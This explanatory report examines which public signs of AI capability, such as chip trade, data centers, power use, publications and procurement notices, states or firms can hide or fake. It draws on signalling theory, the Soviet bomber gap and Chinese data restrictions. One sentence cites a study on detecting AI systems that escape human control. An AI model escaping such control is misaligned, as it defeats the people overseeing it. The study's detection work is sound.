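# Which public signs of AI capability are hardest to hide or fake

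## Six public signs of AI capability and what each one measures

Outsiders can seldom look inside a state's or a firm's laboratories to see how advanced its artificial intelligence (AI) is, so they estimate it from publicly observable signs, called indicators. The six main indicators are publications, hiring, trade in AI chips, the construction of data centers (the buildings that house those chips), electricity use and the release of finished models.

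Judging AI capability from public signs becomes hard when someone has a reason to mislead. A government may deny having a large AI project while a rival suspects one, or a firm may tell investors that its model is better than it is. In both cases outsiders have only public evidence, and the other side knows what that evidence is. These judgments could matter a great deal if states ever agreed to limit AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip). It concludes that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the capacity needed for a violation shrinks.

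### What an outsider can observe

Four of the indicators are inputs an organisation needs to build an advanced model: people, chips, buildings and power. The other two, papers and models, are outputs.

Hiring shows how much expertise an organisation is gathering. The evidence comes from employers' job advertisements and from researchers, who list new posts on career networks and in their papers. Advertisements appear before the work begins, but researchers may take time to update their profiles. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment, while six include satellite surveillance. This suggests that people who design such schemes trust evidence from buildings more than evidence from career histories.

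Trade in chips shows how much compute, the processing capacity of specialized AI chips, an organisation could own. The evidence comes from customs records, chip sellers' accounts and analysts' estimates. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute HAI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes a further 1.12 million to China as a whole. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its public database of data centers, allows three months between a chip's sale and its first use.

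Data center construction shows how many chips an organisation will be able to house and cool. Satellite companies sell detailed images, and the European satellite Sentinel-2 supplies coarser ones free, often enough for a monitor to tell when land was cleared and a building was roofed. Many local governments in the United States also publish building, water and air quality permits, which describe plans as well as finished work. Data centers open in stages over months or years, so this evidence appears well before the capability does. Epoch AI can follow projects two to three years into the future, though it often cannot learn who will use the finished building.

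Electricity use comes closest to showing whether the chips are running. A data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while the load of most commercial buildings rises and falls with the working day. Grid operators publish some of the evidence. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centers. Such announcements come before the demand, and consumption statistics are published only after it. Readings for a single customer rarely become public, so outsiders often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

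Publications show what researchers have learned and chosen to share. They include journal articles, preprints and patent filings. Researchers can post a paper the week they finish the work or never release it, while patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. Papers are easy to count, but the counts do not show which country is ahead. Stanford HAI ranks China first in publications, citations and patent output, and the United States first in top-tier models and high-impact patents.

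A model release gives outsiders something they can test for themselves. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the same survey, attributes over 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry. Developers choose when to release a finished model, and outsiders cannot be sure how long it waited. Releases have also become poorer evidence of the effort behind them. According to the chapter, the developers of several of the most resource-intensive models no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model), the dataset size or the training time.

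### Potential and achievement

An input, such as a cluster of chips, shows what its owner could do. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could repeat the training (the computation that produces a model) of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in about four days. By the same estimate, the original run took about 20,000 older chips 90 to 100 days. A monitor, an outside observer who relies on public evidence, who finds such a cluster knows that its owner could train a model on GPT-4's scale, but not whether the owner has done so or has spent the year using the chips to answer customers' queries.

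An output that independent testers have confirmed, such as a model solving a hard problem, shows that some organisation has built a model with that capability. The lack of a release is weak evidence that a capability is missing, because a developer may be holding back a finished model. Missing inputs are stronger evidence, since an organisation with no chips, and no access to anyone else's, cannot have trained a large model.

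However, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, so a cluster too small to matter in one year may matter a few years later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across many sites, to let separate data centers act as one. Because the size of one building would then not limit a training run, they would rather track chips than search for secret buildings.

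### Converting chips into megawatts

A monitor often has figures for chips from one source and for electrical power from another, and needs to convert between them. Power is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. The sites that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, and 1,000 MW is enough for a city the size of San Diego. Compute is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the performance of a site's actual chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that most large training runs use, and divides the result by the speed of one H100, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

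An H100 draws 700 watts. Patel and Nishball add about 575 watts for each chip's share of the rest of its server, which makes 1,275 watts per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. Storage, network switches and other machines outside the servers add roughly 10% by their estimate and 14% by Epoch AI's, which raises the total to between 140 and 145 MW, though Patel and Nishball give a total of about 150. So 100,000 H100s draw roughly 130 to 150 MW, depending mostly on how much of the surrounding equipment one counts.

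That is IT power, the demand of the computing equipment alone. The whole site needs more, mainly for cooling. By default, Epoch AI assumes an extra 20% at peak for the largest cloud companies and 40% for everyone else, so a site with the same 100,000 chips would need roughly 155 to 210 MW. Patel and Nishball's figure for a year's consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, averages about 180 MW, which is within that range.

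Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder rate of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 100 MW per 100,000. This is a quarter to a third too low for actual H100s, but it is closer to the average for chips now in service, because many newer designs do more work per watt. The rate varies widely between two of the largest sites on Epoch AI's list. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, or 85 MW per 100,000. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 on 1,037 MW, or 127 MW per 100,000. A monitor who knows the megawatts but not the type of chip could therefore misjudge the compute by about half.

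| What the figure covers | Power for 100,000 |
|---|---|
| H100s, servers only | about 130 MW |
| H100s, with storage and networking | 140 to 150 MW |
| H100s, whole site at peak | 155 to 210 MW |
| H100-equivalents at the two sites above, IT power | 85 to 127 MW |
| H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten's round rate | 100 MW |

### Firms and states as concealers

A concealer is a state or firm that suppresses a true indicator or fakes a misleading one, and how hard it is to do either depends partly on who is trying. A firm hiding information from rivals, investors or regulators can keep quiet about whatever it alone knows, such as the size of a model. It can also keep its contracts confidential. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI finds that the arrangement for any given site is often secret. But a firm cannot stop other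 parties from filing paperwork. A data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application may include the address, the owner, the number of planned buildings and blueprints.

A state hiding its AI capability from other states controls many of the institutions that would expose a firm. It decides whether permits go online, what its statistical office publishes, how freely its newspapers report and how its courts treat employees who leak information. It can also close its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a serious limit on aerial photography, because states are the actors most likely to run large hidden facilities. They add that a published count of the world's large data centers is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese sites.

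Official numbers need particular care. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and inferred from the mismatch that the growth figures were too high. A state's declared computing capacity could be checked against its energy consumption in the same way, but only if the state has not adjusted the energy figures too.

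Many published assessments of these methods assume a harder opponent than a company that only wants to impress its shareholders. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, write with well-resourced governments in mind, so a method they judge fragile may still work well against such a company.

### Who does the monitoring

Research institutes, journalists and market analysts do much of the public monitoring of AI, and they rely on one another's work. The *New York Times* first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's staff then found the buildings by searching satellite images of one county for freshly cleared land and comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta site. SemiAnalysis sells its research to subscribers, and in mid-2024 Patel and Nishball were tracking more than 15 projects with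 room for a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. Stanford HAI collects data on models, computing capacity, energy, publications, patents and talent in one chapter each year.

Treaty bodies use the same kind of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gets most of its information from the states. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes how the agency compares those declarations with its own inspections, government documents, operators' publications, scientific literature and commercial satellite images. The agency's 2025 safeguards report also lists trade information, radar satellites, and software that collects public items for an analyst to validate. AI has no equivalent body, and the agreements that would need one are still proposals.

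All of this counts as open source, which here means information that anyone may lawfully obtain, not open-source software. ODNI's *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* similarly defines open-source intelligence for the US intelligence agencies as intelligence derived "exclusively from publicly or commercially available information", so satellite images that anyone can buy qualify.

States can also use what arms control specialists call national technical means, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes as systems that operate from outside the other country's territory, such as photoreconnaissance satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. The United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, but they have also agreed to protect them legally. The analyst Michael Krepon noted that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty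 of 1972 and its companion agreement were the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. Wasil and colleagues stretch the term to cover informants, customs data and grid data that a state obtains by espionage.

An outside monitor can buy some of the satellite imagery a state could collect, but it cannot lawfully buy intercepted messages or spies' reports, and it has no right to enter a suspect building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) expects social media posts and news reports to reveal hidden construction mainly in combination with inspections. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, likewise treats open sources as one layer among several. It argues that they let people outside the intelligence services and the leading laboratories take part, and that many scattered observers pick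 up traces no central institution could follow alone. That advantage is largest in countries where people are free to publish what they notice.

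## What it costs to hide a sign or to fake one

A concealer can interfere with any of the six indicators, but some are much harder to hide or fake than others, and a monitor should trust the harder ones more. Two scholars worked out much of this reasoning in the early 1970s, one writing about diplomacy and the other about job applications.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act whose meaning is set by convention, such as a diplomatic note. Anyone who knows the convention can send one, honestly or not. An index is evidence that observers believe is firmly linked to the real capability or intention. A survey of his work, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, contrasts signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap",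 with indices, which are too costly or too integral to the actor for that. A ministry's announcement that it has trained a large model is a signal. The waste heat of a running data center is much closer to an index, because nobody can compute on that scale without producing heat.

Jervis's definition depends on what observers believe, and they can be wrong about how firm the link is. Biologists use a stricter one. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, reserves the term for displays that are "functionally and incorruptibly linked" to a trait such as body size or strength. Such a display is reliable without extra effort from the animal, because a small animal cannot perform a large one's display. Few indicators of AI capability meet that standard, so for most of them it matters how much they cost to fake.

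Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) asks what an employer can learn from a diploma when it cannot observe an applicant's ability directly. Spence borrowed the terms "index" and "signal" from Jervis but defined them differently. An index is something the applicant cannot alter, such as age, and a signal is something the applicant can, such as education. By that definition all six indicators are signals, since a state with enough money and time can alter any of them. According to Spence, a signal stays informative only if it costs less for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. If the cost is the same for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

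In his numerical example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, and employers pay people what they expect them to produce. Reaching education level *y* costs a less able worker *y* and a more able one *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

- A less able worker does without the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** must be above 1.
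- A more able worker gets it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** must be below 2.

If *y\** is 1.5, a more able worker keeps 1.25 after paying for the education, which is more than the wage of 1 available without it. A less able worker would keep only 0.5 and so does not get the education, which confirms the employers' belief. If *y\** is 0.8, a less able worker would keep 1.2, so everyone would get the diploma and it would no longer distinguish more able workers from less able ones.

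A faker is like the less able worker, so a sign is reliable only if faking it costs more than the faker would gain. A fake that is too expensive for a firm hoping to lift its share price may be worth the money to a state hoping to deter a war. The same reasoning applies to silence. An organisation with no secret project shows no sign of one without any effort, so silence is good evidence that there is no project only if the owner of a real one would have to give up more than secrecy is worth to stay quiet.

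Employers in Spence's model also eventually see what each worker produces and revise their beliefs before the next round of hiring. Monitors of secret programs seldom get such a correction, and in the 1950s the United States waited about a year for one.

### The bomber gap

American officials of the early 1950s could see very little of the Soviet Union. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, an official CIA history, write that the Soviet state had sealed its borders and secured its telephone and telegraph lines, leaving the usual methods of espionage nearly useless. In August 1953 a CIA officer told an Air Force panel that the best available intelligence on the Soviet interior was German air force photography from the Second World War, which covered nothing east of the Urals. Military displays in Moscow were among the few occasions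 when foreigners could count Soviet aircraft.

A new long-range jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, appeared at the May Day air show of 1954. The CIA's *May Day Parade*, a set of notes apparently on that show, records one heavy jet bomber and nine medium ones, and defers performance estimates until experts have assessed the photographs. The Aviation Day display of July 1955 looked far more alarming. Krepon's *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) says the Soviets flew the same ten Bison and Bear bombers past the reviewing stand six times, and Americans extrapolated production rates from 60 sightings. MiGFlug's blog post *The M-4 Bison* (2026) gives what it calls the most-repeated account, in which ten Bisons passed, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so that observers counted 28. It adds that the CIA then projected 800 Bisons by 1960, while Soviet factories built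 about 93 in total. The two accounts give different numbers, but in both the same aircraft passed more than once.

The supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap. In 1956 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings, which concluded that the Soviet Union had more bombers of the B-52's class than the United States.

Observers had treated the aircraft overhead as an index, and this did prove that the Soviet Union had the Bison, a design that surprised American experts. But they were also using the flypast to estimate how many bombers existed and how fast factories were building them, which required assuming that each aircraft passed only once. Flying a second lap cost little more than fuel. Observers also couldn't tell the Bison's range from the ground. According to MiGFlug, it was about 9,500 kilometres against a requirement of 12,000,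 too short for a return trip to the American heartland.

The display also fails Spence's condition. An air force with 60 bombers and one with ten can both fill the sky over Moscow for an afternoon, and the smaller one may do it more cheaply because it needs fewer crews. A careful observer could have concluded that this type of bomber existed and flew, but could have learned very little about the size of the fleet.

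Historians still dispute whether Moscow meant to deceive anyone, as MiGFlug acknowledges, but American alarm predated the flypast. Verrier, in *Overestimating Soviet Airpower*, dates the habit of overestimating to the early 1940s, and Pedlow and Welzenbach note that pictures of the Bison featured in worried press coverage in the summer of 1954. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that observers' perceptual biases and the interests of their organisations influence which indicators they find credible. A sign is easier to fake when the audience already has a reason to believe it. The US Air Force had such a reason because it was asking for more B-52s, and it claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons.

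The correction came from aerial photographs, which the display could not affect. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, U-2 spy planes made eight flights over the Soviet bloc between 20 June and 10 July 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union. They photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and none of the bases had any Bisons. A government that was showing off its bombers had little reason to hide them, and faking a fleet for the U-2 would have meant putting convincing dummies on any base a plane might photograph. The White House used the evidence to reject the Air Force's request for additional B-52s.

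But the CIA could not tell the public why it had changed its mind. When it began issuing lower figures that November, some members of Congress suspected that someone had inflated the old estimates to win money for the Air Force, or lowered the new ones to save money. A monitor using open sources avoids this problem because it can publish its photographs. The CIA also kept counting aircraft at parades. Its memo *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) lists 178 aircraft, ten of them Bisons, but by then the agency could compare such a count with photographs of the bases.

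### Suppressing is not the opposite of faking

Suppressing an indicator means keeping outsiders from seeing a true sign. One way is to avoid producing the sign, for example by forbidding researchers to write papers. Another is to block access to it, as the Soviet Union did when it closed its borders but kept operating the bases inside them.

Cutting off access to a sign works only against the tools monitors have at the time. Years of border control hid the Soviet bases, but a high-flying camera exposed them within three weeks. Avoiding the sign altogether also works against later tools, because there is nothing for them to detect. But it usually requires giving up more, since a large AI project can do without papers but not without chips or electricity.

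Faking an indicator means producing one that suggests more capability than exists, less, or a different kind. The flypast suggested more. A state could suggest less by declaring a low figure for its computing capacity, or a different kind by saying that a data center serves customers' queries when it is training a new model. Suggesting less usually also requires hiding the true figure, since people who have seen it won't believe the low one.

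A sign that is hard to hide may be easy to fake, or the reverse, so a single score for reliability would not show the difference. Soviet commanders could make their bomber fleet look larger in a parade for the price of fuel, but hiding real bombers from an aircraft that could photograph nine bases in a few days would have been much harder.

### Five kinds of cost

Money is the simplest cost. For hiding a sign, it is the extra spending that secrecy adds to a project, and for faking one, it is the price of the imitation relative to the real thing.

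Delay is a separate cost, and Spence counts time among the costs of signalling. Investors can replace the money a firm loses, but a model finished a year late may already be behind those of its rivals.

Some ways of hiding a project also weaken it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an organisation might keep its staff small to reduce the risk of whistleblowing, or use older chips to make detection through customs data less likely. These steps would leave the project with fewer people or less computing power.

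Fourth, hiding or faking a sign gets harder as more outsiders must cooperate. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With ten such people, the chance that at least one talks within the year is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Real people are not independent, since a state that frightens one contractor frightens the rest, but the risk still grows with the number of people. Governments can also reward people for talking. Wasil and colleagues describe a US program that gives people who report securities violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers received a total of $83 million for exposing the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds.

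Finally, concealment can itself arouse suspicion, especially when it is unusual. Companies routinely keep contracts confidential, so a monitor learns almost nothing from one more secret contract. A permit register that suddenly goes offline is more suspicious, as is a field of research that disappears from scientific journals. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to acquire a reputation for honesty, but states and large AI firms are always in the public eye, and exposure of one fake makes their later true statements harder to believe. Even a fake that people believe can backfire. MiGFlug suggests that the 1955 flypast may have done so by helping to provoke a large American bomber program.

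### What interference does to the evidence

These costs matter because they determine how often a sign appears when it should and how often it appears when it should not. The likelihood ratio combines the two. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hidden project exists than if it does not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if there is a project) ÷ P(evidence, if there is none)

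A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. Above 1, the evidence suggests the project exists, and below 1, that it doesn't. To update an estimate, a monitor multiplies the prior odds by the ratio.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a sign appears with probability 0.8 if a project exists and 0.1 if none does. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 for seeing the sign and 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, for not seeing it. A monitor who initially put the chance of a project at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would raise that to 67% on seeing the sign and lower it to 5% on not seeing it.

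If a concealer suppresses the sign, so that it appears with probability 0.2 when a project exists, seeing it still has a ratio of 2. But not seeing it has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89, which lowers the monitor's 20% only to 18%, so the sign's absence gives little reassurance. If organisations without projects fake the sign instead, so that it appears with probability 0.6 when no project exists, seeing it has a ratio of only 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33, and raises the 20% to just 25%. Seeing the sign is then weak evidence of a project, but not seeing it is still useful evidence against one, with a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5.

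| Illustrative case | Ratio if the sign appears | Ratio if it does not | Where a 20% estimate ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 8 | 0.22 | 67% or 5% |
| Suppression (0.8 falls to 0.2) | 2 | 0.89 | 33% or 18% |
| Faking (0.1 rises to 0.6) | 1.33 | 0.5 | 25% or 11% |

These ratios are right only for a monitor who knows how much interference to expect. A monitor who doesn't will keep using 8 and 0.22. Where signs are being suppressed, that monitor will cut the estimate to 5% instead of 18% when no sign appears. Where signs are being faked, the same monitor will raise the estimate to 67% instead of 25% when one does. Interference can therefore mislead an unsuspecting monitor, but it can only make the sign less useful to one who allows for it.

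If organisations with projects suppress a sign while organisations without them fake it, seeing the sign can become evidence against a project. With the same figures, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33. When two signs vary independently, their ratios multiply, so two clean signs with a ratio of 8 each give 64. Anyone hiding a project also has to keep the signs consistent with each other.

### Adaptation

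A ranking of indicators by how hard they are to hide or fake may go out of date. Once a monitor announces what it watches, a concealer will work on exactly that, and the hardest sign to hide today may be easy to hide in five years. Wasil and colleagues accept that no single method is foolproof, hope that several imperfect methods will cover each other's gaps, and call for exercises in which experts play the part of the violator.

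The history of reconnaissance over the Soviet Union supports the objection. In the late 1940s, Pedlow and Welzenbach write, American aircraft took photographs by flying briefly inland through gaps in Soviet radar coverage. From 1950 Soviet fighters attacked planes that came near the border. By 1954 an adviser to the US Air Force had concluded that a safe aircraft would have to stay above 70,000 feet for its entire mission, and the search for one led to the U-2. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, the CIA flew 24 U-2 missions over the Soviet Union. The flights began in July 1956, and President Eisenhower ended them after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. The claim that nobody could hide an airfield from the U-2 therefore held for less than four years.

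The ranking is still useful despite this objection, because adapting takes effort and time. A government can change what it announces overnight, but it cannot quickly move an existing data center. It also cannot withdraw satellite images that monitors already hold, so a change of method protects only what happens afterwards. Secrecy about monitoring methods would slow concealers down, but the CIA's trouble with Congress shows the drawback of a monitor being unable to explain itself. How hard a sign is to fake therefore always depends on the date and the tools available then.

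### A scale of costs

A three-level scale of low, moderate and high is precise enough for this kind of evidence. Each indicator needs two ratings, one for hiding it and one for faking it. Each rating is based on the least costly method that would mislead a competent monitor working from open sources in late 2026, and the largest of that method's five costs sets the level. A state and a firm can get different ratings for the same indicator because a state controls many of the records that would expose a firm.

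| Cost | To suppress the sign | To fake the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The concealer can act alone and quickly, the project loses almost nothing, and the silence looks like ordinary conduct. | The concealer can make a convincing imitation alone, for a small fraction of what the real thing costs. |
| Moderate | The project loses months or some of its capability, or a few outsiders must keep quiet, or the gap is noticeable. | The imitation takes substantial spending or some outside help, and a determined check would probably expose it. |
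| High | The project loses much of its capability, or many outsiders beyond the concealer's control must keep quiet. | The imitation costs nearly as much as the real thing, or independent parties would have to join in the lie. |

By these definitions, the 1955 flypast was low-cost to fake. A state that values secrecy enough will hide a sign even when the cost of hiding it is high.

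## Publications, patents and public records

Most public records exist because somebody wants them read. Researchers publish papers to earn credit, companies file patents to stop rivals copying an invention, armies post tenders to attract bidders, and governments keep company registers so that businesses can check on one another. Anyone who stops a record to hide something also loses the benefit it provided, which is often the main drawback of suppressing it.

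### What the records contain

A paper can explain a training method well enough for others to repeat it, and it often names the chips used. In September 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on its R1 model, which it said it had trained on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. In a supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged that its preparatory work had also used A100s, older chips that the United States had barred from sale to China. A paper's author list shows which institutions cooperate, and monitors also use it to follow researchers' careers. A patent filing names an owner and describes an invention, but it doesn't show that the owner has built it.

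Procurement notices show what a buyer wants, who won the contract and often the price. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. The notices named 1,560 winners. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

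The researchers then used company registers and websites to look up the founding date, headquarters, registered capital and parent company of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those had opened after 2010. The researchers warn that Chinese ownership structures are often opaque and that many of these firms almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

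### *Silicon Twist* and access to American chips

*Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. Among them were 24 contracts for 97 chips suited to training AI systems. Nearly all the chips were designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi and made in Taiwan and South Korea. CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei's HiSilicon.

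The contracts also showed that the military got the chips through seven intermediary companies, none of which were on the US lists of restricted buyers. Probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export license, since the rules at the time depended mainly on the buyer and the intended use. The researchers recommended basing controls on the chips' technical characteristics instead.

The study could not measure how much compute the PLA had. Only 11 of the 24 contracts gave a quantity, according to *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, a Wccftech news report on the study, so the total of 97 chips is a minimum. The PLA also awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020, any of which could have covered AI products, and the public records don't prove that any chips arrived. Training a model on GPT-4's scale took many thousands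 of chips, so an order for 97 is no evidence for or against a large project. The records were much better evidence of which chips the military preferred and how it got them.

### The restrictions of 2023

In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told data providers to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted at length in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023). The newspaper's unnamed sources said that American think tank reports, including *Silicon Twist* and a CSET catalog of Chinese talent programs, had alarmed senior Chinese officials.

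The think tanks may not have been the only cause. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* traces the closure to September 2022, when the regulator began reviewing large exports of data. A CSET spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the center had no insight into what prompted the curbs. Some databases would probably have closed to foreigners even if nobody had written about chips.

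Scholars lost the most at CNKI, China's main academic database. From 1 April it suspended full-text downloads of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). Its main journals database, which carries almost every Chinese journal, stayed open, as the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reported. The company register Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number, its competitor Tianyancha became accessible only from mainland China, and some foreign clients lost access to the financial data service Wind.

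Some of this came back within a year or so, at different times in different places. HKU Libraries' *Important Notice* (2023), a list the University of Hong Kong kept updating, shows dissertations and proceedings returning in July 2023. East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), a notice from CNKI's North American distributor, reported in March 2024 that proceedings, yearbooks and the census were available again. Dissertations in the humanities, education and economics were open for testing, but those in seven other CNKI subject series, which include the sciences and information technology, were still closed. A month later, Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* listed dissertations as restored, without separating them by subject.

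| Source | Spring 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CNKI journals | Open | Open |
| CNKI conference proceedings | Suspended | Back in July 2023 in Hong Kong, by March 2024 elsewhere |
| CNKI yearbooks and census | Suspended | Back by April 2024 |
| CNKI dissertations | Suspended | Back in July 2023 in Hong Kong, from April 2024 at Stanford |
| CNKI patents | Suspended | Still suspended on the Hong Kong and East View lists |
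| Qichacha and Tianyancha | Chinese phone number or address needed | Still so in mid-2023 |

Researchers adapted quickly. The China Project found that some connected through Chinese internet addresses, others paid sellers on the shopping site Taobao for documents, and others replaced a canceled data series with something comparable. But China also widened its anti-espionage law that year, and Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego told The China Project that even using publicly available information could now count as a violation. For a monitor who relies on open sources, material that is risky or unlawful to obtain is no longer fully open, even if a determined analyst can still get it.

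The restrictions also had a drawback for Beijing. Tessa Baker of CSET warned that analysts without Chinese data might exaggerate China's advances based on hearsay, much as American officials had overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), by the research director of CNAS, the other think tank the *Journal* had named, argued that less information makes miscalculation and conflict more likely. A government that wants to look weaker than it is would gain little from restrictions that lead others to overestimate it.

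### What monitors could still read in 2026

Military procurement records turned out to be hard to close to the public. For *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for the data firm WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies. PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China. Like those in *Silicon Twist*, these records do not show whether the chips arrived.

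McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA laboratory that openly asked in May 2025 for sixteen H100s, which the United States bars from sale to China, to support research using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. A July 2024 notice was for ten million core hours on a supercomputer whose operator could also supply older Nvidia chips. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say the documents cannot show how much of it the PLA uses.

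Universities buy such chips too. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in contracts dated July 2025 to mid-January 2026. They cost about $1.7 million in total, or roughly $30,000 each.

The PLA has reason to keep posting notices because it wants small commercial companies to bid. McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organisations listed as bidders in the 2,857 award notices they studied. A tender that thousands of companies can find is also easy for foreign analysts to find. Moving every purchase to invitation-only contracts would hide more but shut out newer suppliers.

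The authorities can still take old notices down. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, but it cites no individual documents, partly because the requests are no longer online. Anyone who saved copies still has the evidence, but readers cannot check the quotations against the originals. Foreigners may also be losing access to other official pages. California Insider mentions a February 2026 study that found more than half of Chinese government websites unreachable from abroad, though this is a secondhand report from a weak source.

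### China's missing supercomputers

Operators can also leave their machines out of a public record that stays open. The TOP500, published every June and November, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by benchmark results that their owners choose to submit. China first led the list in 2010 and later largely withdrew. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says Chinese submissions ended in 2023. Both dates may be right, since older and smaller Chinese systems stayed on the list after the fastest ones stopped appearing.

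The operators had a strong reason to withdraw. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a license to buy American technology. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide matching Chinese centers on the TOP500 to names on the Entity List. By withdrawing, the operators gave up only some prestige and might keep their suppliers.

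Operators of Chinese supercomputers stopped submitting benchmarks, but their users still wanted scientific credit and published papers that revealed the machines. Papers written for the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards outstanding scientific work on supercomputers, described two Chinese systems, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, that were not on the TOP500 list. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said after a 2023 workshop in Beijing that three Chinese machines of the newest class might already be running. He told Ling, in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that outsiders had a general idea of their design from research papers.

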